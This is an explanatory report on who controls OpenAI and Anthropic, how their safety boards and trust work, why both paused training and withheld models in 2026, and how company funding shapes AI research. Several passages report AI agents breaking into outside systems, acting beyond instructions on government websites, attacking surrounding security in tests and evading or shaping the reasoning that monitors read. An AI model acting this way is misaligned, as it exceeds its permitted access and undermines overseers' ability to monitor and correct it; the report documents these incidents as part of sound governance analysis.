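If the committee halted a model and Altman released it anyway, the foundation could remove the company's directors or try to enforce its contract, and California could go to court. Altman would probably avoid a direct confrontation, because he would be openly breaking an agreement with a state that had made safety a condition of the company's restructuring.

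He would have less drastic options. Managers could treat a disputed launch as a commercial matter outside the committee's authority. The foundation's board could also change the committee's members. The California agreement names Kolter as the first chair but doesn't prevent the board from replacing him with another director who sits only on the foundation's board.

If the foundation had to remove the company's directors or chief executive, it would face much the same problem as the board did in 2023. Employees could threaten to leave again, and a rival could offer to hire them. The states couldn't make researchers stay, although they can hold OpenAI to its agreements.

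A stock market listing would add to the pressure. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC story cited by Not For Private Gain. New stockholders would get no vote on directors unless the foundation agreed to give them one. But they could sell their shares if they heard that a model was delayed, and employees who own shares would see that same day how much the delay had cost them.

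## Can Anthropic's trust overrule the people who run the company?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no authority over daily management. It can choose and dismiss four of the seven directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive. But the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

### The trust's special share

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 as a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. Its aim is the same as the company's stated public benefit. Its power comes from a single share, called Class T. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, divides the company's shares into five classes:

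| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own together | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
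| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and the founders decide that vote if they agree among themselves. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so together they hold more than 50.1% of the general vote. If most of the founders can't agree, their special share follows the way the Class A votes split, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

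Outside investors have very little say. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the listing, but neither stake carries a general vote, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote.

The trust's majority is four of seven directors, but Sharma notes that appointing one of the four requires additional approval. If that approval were refused, the trust would have only three.

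### How the trust could stop a model

Suppose the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed. They could try several things, roughly in this order:

1. They could advise against the release. Trustees are supposed to advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, but the leaders can ignore them.
2. In some cases they could refuse to approve the company's risk report.
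3. They could urge the directors they had appointed to vote against the release. These directors would not have to agree, because their legal duties are to the company.
4. They could replace the directors who refused.
5. The new majority on the board could order Amodei to hold the model back, or dismiss him.

The second step is the trust's most direct power over a model. Under Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the most serious risks, Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if they want to go ahead largely because other companies' systems already create much of the same danger, Sharma writes, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. In 2025 the policy only entitled the trust to see the report beforehand.

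This looks like a narrow veto. Amodei could avoid it by basing his case on the model's safeguards instead of on comparisons with rivals. The veto is also part of a company policy, which Anthropic can rewrite more easily than the rights attached to a share.

The later steps would take time, because the trust would have to find new directors who were willing to serve and to confront the chief executive, while a company can release a model within days of deciding to. It is also unclear how a disputed release would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on such a decision.

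The board now has a safety and risk committee, which it lacked when Stelling and colleagues compared the companies. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story reprinted by KSL, the committee's members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The trust had appointed both. Sharma says the committee helps oversee safety, which sounds weaker than the OpenAI committee's right to halt a release.

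Anthropic must also give the trust advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares as examples. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block major decisions, but it could block most decisions only indirectly, through those directors.

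The trustees depend on the company for information, although they have a broad right to ask for it. Anthropic can refuse a request in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense, according to lawyers who designed the trust, writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

### Who can overrule the trust

From the beginning, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described in 2023. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic included these provisions because the trust was an experiment and might turn out to be badly designed.

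Critics thought the failsafe might make the trust worthless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders couldn't settle the argument because Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret for about three years, until publishing it with its prospectus on October 26, 2026.

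By then the founders were about to receive their special share, which changed who could use the failsafe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but he doesn't think the founders can do it alone. That fits the 2023 design, since 50.1% is not a supermajority. Outside investors have even less chance of overruling the trust without the founders.

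Employees therefore matter in any serious dispute between the trust and the founders. In 2023 OpenAI's employees reversed their board's dismissal of Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they would also have a formal vote. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, the founders and staff might well unite against them. But the founders would find it much harder to overrule the trust if the staff shared the trustees' worries about a model.

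Few people or organizations can sue to enforce the trust's rules. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' joint company can enforce the agreement. Outside shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit, according to Sharma. About a third of the stock carries no vote and doesn't count toward that threshold, but a 10% holding would still be worth roughly $100 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for the listing. OpenAI's arrangement is easier to enforce on the public's behalf because California can sue OpenAI.

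### Three directors against three

In early October 2026 the trust had the right to a majority on the board but did not have one. loops lists six directors on October 7:

- the trust had appointed Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix;
- the holders of common shares had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president;
- investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

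The seventh seat was empty. It belonged to the trust, whose earlier appointee, the technology executive Jay Kreps, had resigned in May.

Suppose the board had voted that week on whether to delay a model, with the trust's three directors in favour and the other three, including Amodei, against. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei, who held that post, would have defeated the delay. If a fourth trust director had also voted for the delay, it would have passed by four votes to three.

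The board may never have split like this, and the directors the trust appoints don't necessarily vote together. But the trust's majority is so small that one empty seat removes it.

Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted on an online forum that the trust's appointees first became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when Narasimhan joined. Kreps left the following month, ending that majority after less than seven weeks. The trust was responsible for filling his seat, but it was still empty on October 7, more than four months later.

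The seat may still have been empty when the shares began trading in November. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists no new director between October 26 and November 10, when the company began presenting the share sale to investors.

The trust did better on the longer timetable. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and it did so more than a year early. But the trust had also left an earlier vacancy open for a long time. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an earlier LessWrong post, criticized it for not replacing a director who had left.

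### How independent are the trustees?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have elected new ones since. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Anthropic (2026) says they hold no equity in the company, so they don't gain when a launch raises the share price.

Anthropic still has a say in who becomes a trustee. Trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about appointments, and must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, a company founder. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's control therefore allows Amodei to sit on the committee.

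Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for the US government's AI safety institute, and has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Shah now serves with former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

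The prospectus says trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the current four made a career in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because the trustees' main task is to choose directors, and Bernanke, who ran a central bank through a financial crisis, should be a good judge of who would stay calm in one. But trustees also have to approve some risk reports, and without an AI safety specialist they may find it hard to question the company's researchers.

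The directors whom the trust chose, Hastings, Narasimhan, Liddell and Kreps, had all run or helped run large organisations, and none was known mainly for work on AI safety. Experienced executives may be less intimidated by a chief executive than academics would be, but they may also be inclined to give commercial reasons a lot of weight.

The most awkward fact about the trust's independence is that one trustee left to work for the company leaders he had overseen. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

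Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic in the hope of a job. But a trustee who did want one would have reason to stay on good terms with the people he was supposed to check, and the ban on owning shares doesn't remove that incentive. A rule that former trustees must wait a few years before working for Anthropic would help, though it might put off some good candidates.

Stubbs had a much weaker tie to the company. Until shortly before his appointment, he advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI and helped its members get access to models including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Many universities buy such access, so we can infer little from this about how he will act as a trustee.

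Trustees choose their own successors, so the first few choices matter a lot. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### The promise to pause

The trust's influence is hardest to find in Anthropic's biggest change of safety policy, its decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Early versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's dangers. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

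The argument is reasonable if a pause by Anthropic would leave the danger unchanged. But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. A promise to pause also matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic gave up its promise during fierce competition. The company has kept to this reasoning since. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow the development of the most capable models only as part of an industry-wide effort, not on its own.

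It is unclear what the trustees thought of the February change. The earlier policy allowed the board to amend it after consulting the trust, so the trustees presumably had a chance to object. They could not have blocked the change through the board, because their appointees did not become a majority until April. But according to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February, so it could have hurried to fill the fourth seat if it had considered the change a disaster.

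The case is therefore only weak evidence against the trust. Anthropic gave up a burdensome promise, and the trust either agreed, objected without success or had little say. The current policy does at least require the trust to approve any report in which Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are dangerous too, which is close to its argument for dropping the promise. If the trustees ever refuse to approve such a report and the refusal becomes public, outsiders will have much better evidence of their influence.

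A critic could also object that Anthropic warns of the dangers of advanced AI while racing to build it. The prospectus partly supports this objection. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

Anthropic's general defence of building frontier models dates from 2023, when it wrote that it could not do effective safety research without them and that commercial success helped to pay for them. This explains why a company worried about AI would compete to build it, but not when the company should stop, which is the kind of question Anthropic created the trust to help with.

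### The case for the trust

Defenders of the trust can first point out that no outside shareholder can remove the trust's directors, however much stock it owns. Investors who are angry about a delayed product can sell their Anthropic shares, which may hurt employees who own stock, but they can't vote against the directors responsible, as investors in most listed companies can.

Directors who know this may behave differently even if the trust never steps in. A director the trust appointed can oppose a profitable launch without worrying that investors will vote them out. Managers who expect that opposition may drop a risky plan before it reaches the board.

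The trust may also have been quiet because it has had little to object to. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had designed the trust mainly for extreme events and did not expect it to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. When managers restrict a model themselves, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the trustees have no need to overrule them. When Zachary Robinson left the trust, he said in a statement published by Anthropic that the company's leaders had stayed committed to safety as it grew. Departing trustees usually speak politely of the organization they are leaving, but Robinson had seen more of the company than its critics had.

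A weakness of this defence is that it is hard to disprove, because outsiders can't tell whether the trust doesn't need to act or doesn't dare to. The trustees could help by publishing a short yearly account of the reports they approved or refused and the actions they were notified of. They could leave out technical details.

Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's because of the failsafe, according to Fortune (2026). But they wrote before the listing, and since then investors have generally needed the founders' votes to pass anything.

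In the forum post *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor who also supports the trust is more worried about the founders, warning that their control after the listing might effectively surpass the trust's. The professor calls the trust "the best mechanism we have left" for holding AI companies' leaders to their stated missions, but admits that this is faint praise.

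That control won't last forever. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes hostile takeovers harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. By that time, the trust's members may be people none of the founders chose.

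## What led AI companies to hold back models in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026, and both delayed or restricted models because of what those models might do. The decisions slowed the companies down and cost them money, so they are the kind of change a safety board is supposed to bring about. But the companies mostly attribute the decisions to alarming incidents and to the people who tested the models.

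### Anthropic's restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company first gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI found some support for the company's concern in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

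On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, described the release as "deliberately more conservative".

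For about two months, Anthropic gave up most of the potential customers for its best model. The loss is hard to estimate because the restriction also advertised the model's power, and the company used the time to build safeguards it needed anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have advised Anthropic to restrict the model but was in a weak position to insist, because its appointees first became a majority of the board that same month.

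### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's measures followed a security failure. During a test in July, its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI immediately stopped some research in which models could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Other research and product work continued.

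OpenAI didn't announce the pause until August 18 and didn't say when it had begun, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates it to July. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

Meanwhile OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

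- It can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, and work out how to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High" for cyberattacks. It requires safeguards for models at the "Critical" level during development as well as before release. The company therefore stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all the tasks the model carried out on its own as an agent.

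The two-week pause was over by August 18, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted that run on August 28 and continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company preparing to list its shares at a valuation of perhaps a trillion dollars. Monitoring may cost much more over time, because it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI also expects staff to stop any activity that sets off a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

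The delay to Astra itself was short. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after first saying it might meet the threshold. A limited group of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

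OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one simulation, models faced very hard or impossible tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read, which makes the monitoring less reliable.

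### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic at first argued, on August 14, that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause followed two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had reported the incidents in late July and disclosed the pause at the start of September, so the pause was probably under way when the company said that none was necessary.

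Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. That may be better evidence of a costly change than the pause is, because those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell.

### The model OpenAI withheld

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI found no sign that they had exposed private information. Hours after the disclosure, the company paused training of its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

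On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was withholding a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

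Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also released two cheaper models that autumn, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). The next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, along with GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI compared the new model's performance with that of GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that it never released the version in between. If so, the decision left OpenAI without an upgrade to its best model for about seven weeks. It is unclear when the September training pause ended.

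### Who raised the concerns?

| Decision | What raised the concern | Who explained it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | The model's hacking ability | The company |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | Chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki |
| OpenAI delays Astra, August | Internal tests and expert assessments | The company |
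| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | Two incidents during testing | The company |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | Agents' conduct on government websites | The company |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its own researchers | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |

All three training pauses followed incidents. The companies restricted or delayed the three models because of what people inside them learned about the models before release.

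OpenAI's written threshold clearly mattered for Astra. It gave the staff who ran the tests a rule to cite, and it required the company to add safeguards during development. It explains the first training pause less well. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited the Astra finding. But Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, had said at a conference about two weeks earlier that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Forlini dates OpenAI's conference presentation to August 5, the day before the company reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6.

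The threshold can't explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra either, because the company had already released a model at the Critical level. The "bar" Jain mentioned must have been a different standard, probably one for staying within instructions. This is the strongest case for the influence of OpenAI's researchers, because they objected to a particular model and the company held it back.

This is also the decision outsiders know least about. OpenAI hasn't published the test results that fell short, and Jain's statement doesn't show whether any executive wanted to go ahead. If everyone agreed, the researchers supplied information and didn't have to persuade anyone.

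### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", soon after it appeared on July 28, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause.

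The statement addressed governments because its signers thought no company could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both would be better off if both cooperated.

Suppose, for example, that there are two companies, and each one that slows down makes the world safer by an amount worth 2 to each company. A company that slows down alone also loses 3 to its rival in customers and staff. If both slow down, each gains 4. If only one does, it ends up with 2 − 3 = −1 and its rival gains 2 + 3 = 5. Each company therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and gain nothing.

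If a pause is so short that only 1 passes to the rival, a company that pauses alone gains 2 − 1 = 1, so it has reason to pause whatever its rival does. This may be why companies that said they could not slow down alone still paused for a few weeks.

Some people in the industry credited the statement with the August pauses. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many believe works at OpenAI, asking whether the pauses were a "success story" for the statement. But Roon also hoped that next time companies would act before "any absurd loss of control events", which implies that the incidents had been necessary for the pauses to happen. If Condon is right that OpenAI's pause began in July, it may have started before the statement came out.

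The signers also included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement within hours, so this was not simply employees putting pressure on their bosses. Still, 267 of the 1,134 people on the list had signed anonymously when akrolsmir (2026) copied it in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. Some of them may have doubted that their employers would approve of their signing.

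Employees could put pressure on OpenAI more directly by leaving. By August the company had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and other senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. The threat of departures had defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, and fear of more departures may have made its managers more cautious in 2026.

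### Did the boards play a part?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the legal right to halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally asked for delays to two earlier models. It could have done the same with Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra. Its proceedings are confidential, so one would expect no public account of its role even if that role had been decisive.

OpenAI did not mention the committee when it explained the August pause or when it described GPT-6 Astra's safeguards in September. TechCrunch reported that month that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's, in a story that Сизов (2026) published in Ukrainian as *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views. The committee presumably approved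 Astra, but there is no public sign that it asked for changes first.

Christiano announced on September 9 that he was joining the committee, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra nineteen days later. The timing would be consistent with the committee having become more demanding. However, OpenAI credits its researchers, and outsiders cannot verify that the committee played any part in the decision.

The committee probably didn't set most of the rules that managers later followed. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, five months before the committee existed, and Axios reports that most of the document still dated from then. The committee may have influenced the 2025 revision, and managers may take the rules more seriously because directors can check compliance, but neither kind of influence would leave much evidence.

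Comparing companies provides some indirect evidence that boards influence these decisions. Every major AI company had reported a security incident by mid-August, according to Axios, but OpenAI and Anthropic were the first two to reveal that they had paused training. They are also the two with unusual legal structures meant to protect a public mission. A board responsible for protecting that mission might make managers more willing to pause training, even if it never orders them to.

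There are other explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had worse incidents or more dangerous models than their rivals, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to join them. Rivals may also have paused without announcing it. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks, compared with two weeks at OpenAI, although its board's safety committee appears to have weaker powers than OpenAI's. If formal powers had been the main cause, OpenAI's pause would probably have been longer.

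### What else did the companies gain?

Holding back also had commercial advantages. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan describes them as competing to look the most attentive to safety without falling so far behind that they lost customers. A two-week pause suits that purpose well. But a company that wanted only good publicity would probably have announced its pause when it began. OpenAI waited until the two weeks were over, and Anthropic had just said publicly that it didn't need a pause.

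Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, suspects that OpenAI had another motive, which was to free up computing power. When Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Training uses the same kind of computing power as serving customers, so a pause could have relieved the shortage. The shortage can't explain the August pause, because it came from heavy use of Astra, which OpenAI had not released by then. But it could have made the late-September pause easier to accept.

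After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Lieu's office says would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. TechSpot raised the possibility that a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI's slowdown, but the post it quoted was from August 10, after OpenAI had publicly said it was slowing down.

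President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI had told his administration in August that it planned to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, but a White House official called this voluntary. The prospect of new laws may have influenced OpenAI more, since a company that shows restraint can argue that it doesn't need new rules. OpenAI withheld Astra the day before AI executives met Trump and signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The timing suited OpenAI, but the researchers' concerns could still have been real.

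Customers seem to have had the least influence on companies' decisions to hold back models. The delays hurt them, and no large customer is known to have asked for one.

### What outside experts asked for

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, welcomed the August pause. She argued that good pacing means companies take enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, whether they choose to or have to, rather than delay for a fixed period.

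Three academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* also approved of the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

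Fazl Barez of Oxford called the decision "great news" but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He wanted independent oversight and a way for outsiders to learn how companies make them. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing down was irrelevant and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. He thought that less changes as AI companies talk more about slowing down.

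Both companies agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review their incidents. The reviews could establish what went wrong in July, but they would come after the harm and wouldn't give METR a say over the next release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies, rather than each one deciding as problems arise.

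## Does money from AI companies change what universities and non-profits say?

METR, the non-profit that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to review their security incidents, refuses payment from AI companies. But it can't review an incident unless the company gives it access. Many university researchers and some other evaluators take company money, as grants or as fees for testing models. They have no power over products, so their influence depends on people believing what they say.

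### How money could matter

Money can shape research without anyone asking for a particular result. A grant pays for research jobs, which affects who works on a subject, and researchers who need another grant propose questions they expect the funder to like. A contract may let the company read a report before publication or remove parts of it. Companies also control things that researchers can't easily get elsewhere, such as unreleased models and large amounts of computing power. A researcher who wants to stay on good terms with a company may drop a criticism without being asked.

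The tobacco industry achieved a lot just by choosing which research questions to fund. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes a research council that cigarette companies set up in the 1950s. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Those in charge of funding rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous.

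Influence is hard to tell apart from selection, in which a funder picks people who already agree with it. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, half of them sympathetic to AI companies and half critical. A company funds 16 of the sympathetic ones and 4 of the critics, and nobody changes their mind. A survey would find that 80% of the funded researchers are sympathetic, against about 43% of the others, and this gap could be mistaken for the influence of the money.

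Even if the money changes nobody's mind, companies can change the field by choosing whom to fund. If each funded researcher hires two people who share her views, the field will have 82 sympathetic researchers and 58 critics, raising the sympathetic share from 50% to 59%. To find out whether money also changes minds, somebody would have to compare what the same people wrote before and after they received it.

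### What the funding studies measured

Abdalla and Abdalla also made the best-known count of company money in AI ethics. They recorded whether each of 267 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from any of 14 large technology companies, or worked for one.

| Professors | Had direct research funding or awards | Had any financial tie |
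|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a recent paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure covers any tie at any point in a career, including an internship or a scholarship. The percentages leave out professors whose websites gave too little information. Among the 49 who had written on ethics, 16 were left out for this reason, so the true share with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

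Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have had direct funding than those who worked on AI in general, so the figures give little reason to think companies singled out ethicists.

Abdalla and Abdalla's count shows how many professors company money could influence, rather than how many it did, because they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. They think the incentives distort research and that repeated friendly contact makes a company's view of ethics seem normal, though they don't claim that the companies intended to influence anyone. They also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI and society in the journals *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a financial tie, but 17 is a small number.

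In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funding acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. These are low estimates because they miss companies that paid an author's salary but gave no grant for the paper.

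Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies chose strong researchers or popular subjects. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that company-funded papers tended to cite one another, but by a margin of only about 2%. That is weak evidence of a closed circle, and it does not show whether the papers' conclusions favoured the companies.

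A newer paper, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, traces 519 evaluations that companies cited in 75 system cards, the reports they publish about their models. The companies did 68% of the evaluations themselves. A few outside organisations did much of the rest, and some of them had received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

### Facebook's institute in Munich

Facebook's gift to the Technical University of Munich is a useful case because both sides described the terms. Facebook promised an initial $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (Quiñonero Candela, 2019, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*). The university gave the sum as €6.5 million (Technical University of Munich, 2019, *Facebook supports research at TUM*).

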